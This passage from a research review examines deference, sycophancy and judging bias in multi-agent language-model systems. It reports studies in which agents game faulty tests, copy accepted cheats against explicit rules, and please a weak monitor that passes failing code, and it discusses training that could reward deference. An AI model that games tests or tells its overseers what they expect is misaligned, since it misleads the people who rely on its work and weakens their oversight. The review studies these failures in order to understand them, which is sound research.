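However, an answer key lets the researchers check an answer after the run. It doesn't help a manager during the run, because the manager never sees it. What the manager needs is something to check against, such as a passage that contains the answer. With that change, the idea fits the results rather better:

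| Study and task | What the manager or reviewer could check against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Muralidharan and colleagues, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA | Little beyond the question | Flat ahead |
| Wang and colleagues, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue | Passages that contain the evidence | Layered ahead with all three models |
| Wang and colleagues, MuSR | A long story that requires inference | Flat ahead with two of three models |
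| Agachan and colleagues, specifications | The product listing | No difference, almost no errors |
| Agachan and colleagues, analysis and advice | Customer reviews, but no settled answer | Flat slightly ahead |

This pattern deserves only modest confidence because it was found after the fact in studies that differ in almost everything else. The first row is also uncertain because Muralidharan and colleagues report inconsistent results for Social IQa, a test of social reasoning. Their significance test gives a gap of only 0.89 points, but the accuracies they list for each model imply an average gap of 9.5 points. If the larger figure is right, flat teams did about as well on social questions as on the other two tests, and the contrast between types of task mostly disappears. A proper test would keep the team and the questions the same and vary only whether the manager can see the source material.

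Other comparisons suggest that asking only whether a system has a hierarchy may be too coarse. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), which covers more than 25,000 task runs, found that agents working in a fixed order and choosing their own roles beat centralised coordination by 14% in teams of 16. The same arrangement beat fully autonomous coordination by 44%, so some structure helped even without a central coordinator. In industrial scheduling, *When Does Hierarchy Help?* (2026) found that changing how agents coordinate usually altered the results more than changing the model did.

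Putting one agent in charge may have little effect. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of agents that spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some swarms received a prompt that made one agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it. This made little difference compared with a prompt that only told them to form teams. However, the games were bad in every version, which might have hidden a real benefit or harm.

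### Agreement among peers

Models also defer to agents that have no authority over them. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, using debates in which two or three agents answered a question and then saw each other's answers over five rounds. The agents ran on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B and answered questions from CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. The debaters settled the answer among themselves in one version, while a judge picked one debater's answer in the other.

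Their main measure is the disagreement collapse rate. It starts from the cases where the agents disagreed at first and at least one of them was right, and gives the share that didn't end with the right answer agreed:

collapse rate = (such cases that end without agreement on the right answer) / (all such cases)

For two Qwen debaters on CommonsenseQA, the collapse rate was 82% without a judge and 41% with one. For two Llama debaters, it fell from 86% to 41%. These figures probably make debate look worse and judges look better than they are. When there is no judge, two debaters who both keep their answers count as a collapse, even though neither gave in. A judge always makes a decision, so only a wrong choice counts. Accuracy changed less. Adding the judge raised the two Qwen debaters from 83.6% to 86.7%, while a single Qwen model working alone scored 85.5%. With three debaters, the judge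 sometimes raised the collapse rate. For two Qwen debaters and one Llama debater, it rose from 43% to 59%, although overall accuracy still increased slightly.

Yao and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5-mini, rate how much each agent echoed the others instead of reasoning for itself. Debaters with higher ratings abandoned right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.902. For judges, the correlation between echoing and collapse was 0.639. The correlation for debaters is high partly because Yao and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini whether an agent had changed its response to match the others, which a debater who abandons a right answer has often done.

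A more direct test varied the agents' prompts on an eight-step scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Accuracy was generally worst when all the debaters were highly agreeable. The best teams were less agreeable overall but often mixed the two types, presumably because at least one debater has to be willing to accept a good argument. The effects were modest. For two Qwen debaters on CommonsenseQA, accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 83.9%. Changing the judge's agreeableness had little effect. No agent directed the debaters, and the judge hadn't written their instructions, so the results concern agreement among peers with a separate judge.

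Anthropic found a larger loss of accuracy in groups of four peers, which had no orchestrator to defer to. Each group chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were scattered among individual agents. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups on the other Claude models in only 17% to 36%. Some of this loss probably came from agents failing to mention or press a decisive fact, rather than from giving in to the others.

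Agents in charge also defer to the agents they lead. In Huang and colleagues' group discussions, the majority's view prevailed even when the moderator initially disagreed. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) tested eight models in more than 12,000 episodes as senior agents that make decisions based on subordinates' reports. The models adopted a planted procedural error in only 2.9% of rulings, but followed a majority of generic reviews in up to 71% of decisions. An orchestrator whose three subagents share a mistake may therefore be at least as likely to adopt it as to correct it.

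### Orchestrators that workers can't see

A subagent can weigh an orchestrator's opinion only if it knows whose opinion it is. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) studied teams in which subagents lacked this information, as part of an experiment with 365 runs, each with five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Some teams had a visible leader that summarised the discussion under its own name. Others had a hidden orchestrator that edited and redistributed messages, which the workers saw as updates to "team policy". The rest had no leader. Half the conditions also added long ethical instructions to every agent's prompt.

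In the first task, an automated building manager made increasingly coercive demands on the group, and Fukui measured what the paper calls dissociation. The index is

DI = z(m) + z(p) − z(s)

where m is the share of an agent team's actions that were private monologue, p is the number of protective words and s is the number of sexual words. The z means that each quantity is expressed in standard deviations from its average over all runs. Under the long ethical instructions, teams with a hidden orchestrator scored 0.65 and teams with a visible leader scored −0.34, a difference of nearly one standard deviation (g = 0.975). Visible leaders made no significant difference compared with having no leader.

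The term "dissociation" suggests more than the index measures, which is based on keyword counts and the amount of private text. The hidden orchestrators had the highest scores, but their prompt told them to work behind the scenes and that the others didn't know they existed, so it isn't surprising that they said less in public. The comparison also changed the type of message along with visibility, since one was a summary signed by a leader and the other was an anonymous change of policy.

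The second task was a review of a software specification with three planted errors. Every team in every condition found at least one of them. In Fukui's view, this does not show that the hidden orchestrators left the agents unaffected, because output alone would have missed the differences seen in the first task. But the study also found no damage to the work. To measure deference, an experimenter would need to have the hidden orchestrator include a false statement in one of its policy updates. The experimenter could then count how many workers repeated it and compare that with how many repeated the same statement from a visible leader or a peer.

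## Can training on the orchestrator's scores teach deference?

A subagent that defers to its orchestrator in one run starts the next run unchanged, because only training alters the underlying model. A habit learned in training from one orchestrator's scores could therefore show up in all the model's later work. Such training would probably teach some deference if the orchestrator scored work against its own instructions and those instructions were sometimes wrong. This is only a prediction from how the method works. No study seems to have trained subagents on the scores of the orchestrator that instructs them and then measured whether they defer more. The evidence comes from economic theory, early work on mazes, and experiments on related arrangements.

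### How scores change a model

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that scored well. One common version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, used to train an orchestrator. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and answer i receives a score r_i. The algorithm then works out how far each answer stands above or below its group:

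A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

A_i is called the advantage. The training step makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A cap keeps any single step small, and an optional penalty helps keep the model close to where it started.

Suppose an orchestrator again asks for the release year of the film *The Calamity Club*, which is really a novel from 2026, and the subagent writes four answers. The table compares the scores from two judges, one using the three-point rubric drawn from the instructions and the other using the original request. The scores are invented, but the advantages are calculated from them using the formula.

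| Subagent's answer | Score by the instructions | Advantage | Score by the original request | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The film came out in 1913" (two answers) | 1 | +0.96 each | 0 | −0.58 each |
| "2026. It's a novel, and I found no film" | 1/3 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.73 |
| "I couldn't find it" | 0 | −1.35 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training on the first judge's scores makes the correct answer rarer and the confident wrong answer more common. This can happen without the orchestrator instructing the subagent to agree or detecting that its scores reward agreement. With the same algorithm and the same four answers, training on the second judge's scores makes the subagent more likely to answer correctly.

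If all four answers had named the 1913 film, they would have received equal scores and the model would have learned nothing from that step. GRPO can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows some of the time. A subagent that always accepts its instructions therefore can't become more obedient, but a better judge also couldn't train it to question them, because it would never produce an answer that did so.

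Most of the obedience that such scores reward is appropriate. In the earlier example, 90 of the 100 tasks had sound instructions, which the subagent should follow. But the scores give it no reason to check the instructions, because following them blindly scores as well as checking first on the 90 sound tasks and better on the 10 faulty ones. It's hard to predict how broad the resulting habit would be. The subagent might learn only to guess when it can't find a film, or it might learn to treat any claim in its instructions as true.

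### The economics of yes men

Economists have studied a similar problem among employees. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm relies on subjective evaluation. In the model, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains it, a boss wants to know some number and has a rough estimate of it, and an employee can work to get a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's estimate. The employee then has a reason to put effort into finding out what the boss thinks.

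The signals are easy to write down. de Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013), in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, use a similar set-up in which the manager and the worker each see the truth plus some random error. Adding a clue about the manager's opinion gives a small illustration of the yes-man problem:

- the worker's evidence: w = x + error
- the manager's opinion: m = x + error, with variance M
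- the worker's clue about that opinion: c = m + error, with variance C

Here x is the true number, and the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero. Let μ be the worker's best estimate of x from the evidence w and its prior beliefs, and let V be the variance of x around that estimate.

Without a clue, the worker's best guess of the manager's opinion is the same as the best guess of the truth:

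E[m | w] = E[x | w] = μ

An employee whose pay depends on matching the manager will therefore report honestly. Once there is a clue, the two guesses separate:

E[x | w, c] = μ + V / (V + M + C) × (c − μ)

E[m | w, c] = μ + (V + M) / (V + M + C) × (c − μ)

Suppose the worker is estimating how many weeks a project will take. Its evidence points to 10 weeks and a remark suggests that the manager expects 16, with V = 1, M = 4 and C = 1. The worker's honest estimate is 11 weeks, but the report that best matches the manager is 15. The four-week difference comes from M, the manager's error. If the manager were always right, M would be zero and the two reports would agree, so the incentive to flatter does more harm the less reliable the manager is.

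The manager can't simply correct for the flattery. In this example, the report is one-sixth the worker's own estimate and five-sixths the clue. A manager who knew these weights could calculate the worker's estimate, but doing so would multiply the clue's error by five, adding an error with a standard deviation of five weeks. If the clue were perfect, the report would only repeat the manager's opinion.

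Stronger incentives encourage workers to learn about both the project and the manager's opinion. Without a clue to that opinion, the gap between it and the report has a variance of V + M, or 5 here. Perfect evidence about the project would reduce this to 4, while perfect knowledge of the manager's opinion would reduce it to 0. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honesty. However, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) showed in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that what they call an integrity contract can secure both effort and truthful reports, so the trade-off depends on how the contract works.

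Instructions give a subagent clear evidence of what the orchestrator believes. An orchestrator that asks for the year of a film, for example, reveals that it believes there is a film. According to Overcoming Bias, a boss in the situation Prendergast describes should hide any opinion until the last possible moment. An orchestrator could partly do this by passing on only the title, but it can't hide everything because the subagent needs to know what to look for. De Bettignies and Zabojnik found a related tension even when the worker's reward depends on the truth. Sharing the manager's information helps the worker search in the right place, but it can also weaken the worker's incentive to gather new information.

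Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men* points out that some conformity is sensible because an instruction carries information, which is why the honest estimate in the example moved from 10 weeks to 11. The paper also describes the opposite distortion, in which people disobey to seem capable. A judge that gave extra credit for disagreement might teach subagents to do this.

The comparison with employees is imperfect, because Prendergast's argument starts from a firm's need to make people work, and a subagent earns no wage. But training doesn't require the subagent to want anything. It strengthens whatever scores well, so if the orchestrator's opinion is the only thing to score against, a good guess at that opinion scores best. Nyman and Cummins, in *Information Management in Rank-Order Tournaments*, found that competition for promotion produces yes men when the supervisor starts with a strong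 opinion and little information arrives afterwards. By analogy, the risk of deference should be greatest for work that can't be checked mechanically, such as advice or marketing copy.

### Feudal reinforcement learning

Designers can also reward obedience deliberately. Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, built a program that learned to find a goal in a maze. One manager oversaw the whole maze, four managers below it each oversaw a quarter, and further levels divided the maze into still smaller areas. A manager could order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within the current area. Only the lowest level moved the agent.

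Managers rewarded their subordinates for carrying out orders, whether or not this helped with the manager's own task. A subordinate that disobeyed got no reward, even if it achieved what the manager needed. Dayan and Hinton called this "reward hiding". They paired it with "information hiding", under which a subordinate didn't know what task its manager had received.

They chose this arrangement partly because it lets the lower levels learn early. A subordinate can become good at moving east before anyone has found the goal, even if east was the wrong way to go. Obedience also makes a manager's experience more informative. If a manager orders a move east but the subordinate goes west and finds the goal, the manager might wrongly learn that "east" was a good order. The program therefore updated a manager's estimates only when every level below had obeyed. Similarly, an orchestrator may never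 find out about its mistakes if its subagents silently repair them.

In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal program was slower than ordinary reinforcement learning at first but then learned to reach the goal much faster. The pattern was similar after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, because the lower levels had already learned how to get around. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either program and advised caution in interpreting the results.

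The method suits problems that divide naturally into levels and where the orders keep changing, so that skill at carrying out any order eventually becomes useful. On other problems it can be very inefficient, because subordinates have to master every order they receive, including useless ones.

The maze has two other features that make rewarding obedience fairly safe. Whether the agent moved east is a plain fact, so a subordinate can't earn its reward by seeming to obey. Every manager below the top also has a manager of its own, which punishes it when its orders don't work, and the top manager's task is to find the actual goal. Ahilan and Dayan (2019) kept a similar check in *Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchies For Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, which extended the idea to several workers acting at once. The workers earned rewards for achieving the manager's subgoals, while the manager's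 own reward came from the environment.

An orchestrator that judges written work by opinion lacks the first feature. It also lacks the second if nothing penalises it for bad instructions. Unlike the maze program, a language-model subagent can tell the orchestrator that an order makes no sense. A score that rewarded such reports would let the orchestrator learn from its mistakes without teaching the subagent to hide them.

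### Which agents learn in current systems

Some recent systems train only the orchestrator. Nielsen and colleagues, mostly at Sakana AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter model called the Conductor. It writes a plan of up to five steps, chooses a worker for each step from a pool that includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and decides which earlier answers each worker may see. Its reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer, 0.5 if it doesn't, and 0 if the program can't read the plan. The Conductor averaged 77.3 across seven tests, compared with 74.8 for GPT-5 alone.

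The Conductor's workers don't change during this training, so they can't learn deference from its scores. As in the maze, there is also a check on the Conductor from above, because it loses half a point of reward when its instructions lead to a wrong answer.

*Orchestra-o1* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise trained the main agent of a system that handles text, images, audio and video. The agent's reward came from rubrics that compared its decisions, such as which subagent to use, with those in high-quality example runs. The subagents ran on existing models that the main agent picked from a list.

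An experiment that did train the subagents suggests that the worry about pleasing a judge is realistic. In Park's Stanford course project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored "Private" Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, three copies of Llama-3.1-8B discussed a coding problem and submitted a program. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, read the discussion and the code and gave the score used for training. It never saw the hidden tests that showed whether the code worked.

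When each subagent received the whole team's score, the trained teams averaged 0.75 from the monitor on new problems but passed the tests only 50% of the time. The monitor's written reasons included praise for teamwork and peer review, even for programs that failed every test. Park also tried crediting each subagent only with the difference its contribution made to the monitor's score. Those teams averaged 0.63 and passed 60% of the time, so the monitor overrated them much less. With five training runs per method, the reduction in overrating is fairly clear, but the higher pass rate could be chance.

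Unlike an orchestrator, Park's monitor didn't write the subagents' instructions. It was also weaker than the subagents, while many orchestrators are at least as capable as theirs. The study also didn't measure deference. A subagent can learn to please its judge by sounding thorough without accepting the judge's mistaken beliefs.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested, in medicine and science, whether a better judge would solve the problem. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how the score is set. Stronger judges greatly reduced the exploitation but didn't end it, and they couldn't prevent it when the rubric left out important ways to fail. A rubric drawn from the orchestrator's instructions, like the imagined one for the water bottle, would have this gap.

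### Training a model on its own judgments

A model can also write the tasks, set the criteria, judge the answers and learn from the verdicts. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a project from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, gave all these jobs to Qwen 3.6-27B. The researchers supplied a document describing how the model should behave, adapted largely from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The model used it to write 14,274 prompts about ethical dilemmas, with a rubric for each, and checked its rubrics against the document before using them.

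In the reinforcement-learning version, the reward was

R = (share of rubric items met) × (share of the document's sections followed)

An answer that met four of five rubric items and followed seven of the eight sections would score 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.70. A second version sampled 16 answers to each prompt, kept the highest-scoring one that followed every section, and trained the model to imitate it.

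This training shows that a model can learn from its own scores without becoming more sycophantic. On a test in which a user challenges the model's answer, the share of questions it ended up answering correctly rose slightly, from 84.2% to 86.3% with imitation and 85.9% with reinforcement learning. The outside document probably helped by giving the judge a standard other than its own opinion. Without such a document, training could reinforce a judge's preference for its own style. The study had no subagents, and the test measured whether the model gave way to users, so the results are weak evidence of how a subagent would respond to an orchestrator that has already made a mistake.

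### Where sycophancy comes from

Developers usually start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and then train it to follow instructions. A later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's ratings of answers to guide the training. If people rate agreement highly, RLHF should teach models to agree. This became the usual explanation for sycophancy, based on 2023 work by Sharma and colleagues and by Perez and colleagues.

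Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested that explanation by comparing base models with their instruction-trained versions in four model families. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading other models' arguments for a wrong answer. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the base model gave in at least as often as the instruction-trained version. Instruction training seems to have reduced the problem somewhat in these models and can't have been its original source. Kumarappan and Mujoo also cite a formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues (2026), which shows that RLHF amplifies a tendency already present in the base model. The two studies differ on the effect of RLHF, but both conclude that the tendency exists before it.

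A base model can do this without any tendency to please, because it continues text, and "A" is a likely continuation after three sources agree on answer A. The comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the instruction-trained models had also learned from example answers. The models were also small, at roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger current models may behave differently.

How often the model switched answers depended heavily on how the pressure reached it. The main test used 400 questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly and with high confidence when left alone. It switched to the wrong answer on 44% of them when a user insisted on it, on 76% when a user message contained arguments from three named models that all agreed, and on 98% when the same arguments arrived as tool output. Orchestrators often receive their subagents' answers as tool output, while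 subagents usually receive instructions as user messages, so for a model like this one, the orchestrator may be the easier of the two to mislead. Adding one model that argued for the right answer cut the switching by 54 to 73 percentage points.

These results make it more plausible that an orchestrator's scores could teach deference. GRPO can reinforce deferential answers only if the subagent sometimes produces them, and a subagent that already gives in some of the time will do so. The small gains in *SIGMA* suggest that training can also reduce deference when the scores favour keeping a correct answer.

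### Cheating that spreads without training

Subagents can pick up bad habits from work the system has accepted, even if their weights never change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong value, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. In most of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. The results below all come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

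| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Team agent with an empty record | 6% |
| Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Record contains a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record contains an accepted cheat, then a note that an audit reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| Record contains a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

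The third row is especially relevant to an orchestrator that both instructs and evaluates. One sentence about how the system accepts work was enough to make many agents break an explicit rule. These agents did what would be accepted instead of deferring to their instructions when the two conflicted. An orchestrator in the combined role sends both signals, and its subagents may pay more attention to what it accepts than to what it tells them to do.

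Rejecting cheats did little to stop them from spreading. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 workers who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. One likely reason is that rejected code still shows how to pass the faulty test, which no honest solution can pass. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

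The effect varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments also didn't test an orchestrator that both instructs and evaluates. An automatic check usually decided what to accept, and the AI reviewer hadn't written the workers' instructions.

Much of the habit seems to have depended on the conversation history. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. Starting a new context would therefore remove most of the effect.

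That remedy would stop working if a developer trained new subagents on work that an orchestrator had accepted. Imitating accepted work turns the orchestrator's verdicts into training data even without reinforcement learning, and that data would include any cheats or mistaken premises the orchestrator let through. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a training set would cause lasting misalignment.

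## How much do language-model judges favor their own output?

When an orchestrator's subagents run on its own model, it judges text that it might have written itself. Many language-model judges overrate their own output, but the size of the effect varies widely between models and tasks, and some judges underrate themselves. Much of the effect measured in early studies was poor judging in general, not favoritism. In the experiments below, researchers set the questions and the judges only scored or compared answers, so none of them tested a model that both instructs and evaluates others.

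Self-preference bias is the gap between a judge's scores for its own work and for others' work, after correcting both for true quality:

bias = (score for own work − true quality of own work) − (score for others' work − true quality of others' work)

The second bracket removes general leniency, since a judge that adds a point to every score isn't favouring its own output. Correcting for quality matters because a model that judges well often writes well too. In these invented cases, scores run from 0 to 10.

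| Judge | Score for own work | Score for others' work | Raw gap | True quality, own | True quality, others | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better writer, fair | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Average writer, biased | 8 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Better writer, too modest | 7 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 6 | −1 |

The first two judges have the same raw gap, but only the second is biased. The third also scores its own output above the others', but still lower than it deserves.

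### Early explanations

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested language-model judges on news summaries. According to *Manipulating Self-Preference in LLMs*, the judges could reliably identify their own writing, and those that were better at it preferred their own writing more strongly.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed another cause in the same year. They suggested that judges favour familiar text, meaning text with low perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. The model reads the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If p_i is the probability it gave to the token that actually came i-th, then for a text of N tokens

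perplexity = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model. If a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Models mostly write by choosing tokens to which they assign high probability, so a model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes judges that favor low-perplexity text as in effect treating likelihood as quality.

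A judge that favours familiar text can favour its own output without recognising it. It would also favour text from a sibling model, or any other text that reads like its own.

### Three ways to correct for quality

One way to measure how much a model favors its own output is to compare its judgments with those of other models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the "gold judgment" of which answer was better. They then subtracted a model's win rate under the gold judgment from its win rate under its own judging.

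The correction can reverse a conclusion. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it preferred its own 52.3% of the time. The gold judgment favored Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points. Llama favored Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time, so it overrated itself by 4.5 points. Without the gold judgment, the gap between the two models' ratings would have made Qwen look biased toward itself.

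The gold judgment agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons, so it is a rough standard. The measure can also make an incompetent judge look biased. The tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B had a bias of 41.7 points, but a judge that chose at random could get a similar score. It would pick its own answer half the time, so if its answers deserved to win only 8% of the time, it would appear to have a bias of 42 points without favouring its own answers.

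Tasks with checkable answers do not need a panel. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and code. They called self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer was right and the rival's was wrong, and harmful when the reverse was true.

The results for their strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, show why the distinction is useful. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, the judge was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was seldom wrong on these problems.

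The 86% doesn't prove favouritism either. A problem that a model got wrong is probably one it finds hard, and it may be bad at judging anybody's answer to that problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. They took cases where the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer, replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and had the judge vote again:

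excess = P(judge votes for its own worse answer) − P(judge votes for another model's worse answer)

On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B's average probability of voting for its own wrong answer was 54.1%. This is well below the 86% for the same model on the same test, which suggests how much such figures depend on the set-up. Its average probability of voting for other models' wrong answers was 20.0 points lower, so about 34 of the 54 points don't reflect a preference for its own answers. Llama-3.2-3B voted for its own wrong answers 30.6% of the time, 5.1 points less often than for other models' wrong answers.

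The control weakened the original evidence about news summaries in particular. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries about half the time, but chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often.

### What the 51% figure means

Roytburg and colleagues report that only 51% of the examples in earlier findings stayed statistically significant under their control. Each example is one judge on one set of tasks, such as Gemma-2-9B on translation. In their main results, 28 of 54 examples have a p-value below 0.05. If no judge were biased, about three would fall below that threshold by chance, so at least some of these models favor their own output.

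The 51% figure is not the share of verdicts or of judges that are biased, and it gives little indication of how large the bias is. Llama-3.1-8B passed the test on code with an excess of 1.0 point, while Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of 9.4 points on mathematics but narrowly failed because it had only 29 wrong answers to analyse. Some of the combinations that failed may therefore still have a real bias.

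A second figure from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 89.6%, is described in three different ways. In the abstract, it is the share of total self-preference found in the examples that stayed significant. In the conference's lay summary, it is the share of reported instances with no sign of true self-preference. In the body of the paper, it is the share of measured self-preference that disappears under the control, leaving 10.4%. The results support the last description, because the average drop across the 50 combinations outside news summaries is also 89.6%. That average is hard to interpret, though, because judges that were harder on their own output than on others' count as drops of more than 100% and offset judges with a substantial bias.

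Someone running a multi-agent system also has to worry about the errors that the control removes. If an orchestrator accepts a wrong answer because it can't judge the question, the user still gets a wrong answer. The control matters more for choosing a remedy, because replacing the judge with an equally weak model from another developer would fix favouritism but not incompetence.

### Does capability reduce the bias?

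Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 everyday prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all the answers out of 10. Each model then compared its own answers with others that scored within 0.25 points of them, judging each pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often a model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own.

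Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of 22.9 points against itself.

Yang and colleagues also meant the subtraction to remove a judge's general preferences in style, but it probably doesn't. When a judge compares two other models' answers, either can be the designated answer, so a preference for bullet points, for example, cancels out of the baseline. A judge that favors bullet points in any answer and uses many itself would therefore still appear biased. Claude's negative result could likewise mean that it doesn't much favor its own style of answer, even when other models use it.

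Capability made no consistent difference to how much models favoured their own output. Thirteen of the 20 models identified the better answer in at least 80 of 100 clear-cut pairs. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8, and three fell in between. Versions of the same model also differed. DeepSeek-V3-0324 favoured itself by 2.4 points, while the later DeepSeek-V3.2 did so by 22.6.

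Other studies seem to disagree about capability, partly because they measure different things. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models had less bias overall, with 21.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to choose their own answers when those answers were wrong. Both can be true, as a formula from Roytburg and colleagues shows:

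overall bias = (share of own answers that are worse × rate of choosing them anyway) − (share that are better × rate of failing to choose them)

Suppose a strong model judges its own answers against a rival's, and its answers are better 90% of the time. It chooses its own answer in 80% of the cases where that answer is worse and rejects it in 3% of the cases where it is better, so its overall bias is 8 − 2.7 = 5.3 points. Suppose a weak model's answers are better only 40% of the time. It chooses its own answer in 50% of the cases where that answer is worse and rejects it in 40% of the cases where it is better, for an overall bias of 30 − 16 = 14 points. The strong model has the smaller overall bias, but it is more likely to choose its own answer when that answer is worse.

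Question difficulty only partly explains this attachment. On the factual questions, the excess that Roytburg and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5 models rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. An orchestrator is usually the most capable model in its system, so it may make fewer mistakes than its subagents would but be worse at recognising the ones it shares with them.

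Having a judge reason more before its verdict does not reliably reduce self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, the benefit was inconsistent and Qwen models often got worse. Yang and colleagues had more success with a judge that compares two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then chooses the one that wins on most of these criteria. This cut the bias of four strongly self-favouring models by 31.5% on average.

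### Scoring with a rubric

A judge with a rubric gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, which should make its judgments depend less on taste. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether this removes self-preference. Twelve models judged one another's work on three benchmarks. IFEval has simple instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has programming problems with unit tests. HealthBench has medical conversations with criteria written by people, and the majority view of five models served as the reference answer.

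Pombal and colleagues looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and calculated

ratio = (share of its own failures that a judge marks as passes) / (same share for unrelated models' failures)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. They calculated a second ratio for models in the judge's family, leaving out the judge itself.

| Judge | IFEval: own / family | LiveCodeBench: own / family | HealthBench: own / family |
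|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 / 1.16 | 20.15 / 11.91 | 1.54 / 1.37 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 / 1.50 | 5.97 / 8.95 | 1.00 / 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 / 1.10 | 1.78 / 1.62 | 0.93 / 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 / 1.07 | 1.71 / 1.70 | 0.90 / 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 / 1.03 | 1.03 / 1.04 | 1.10 / 1.10 |
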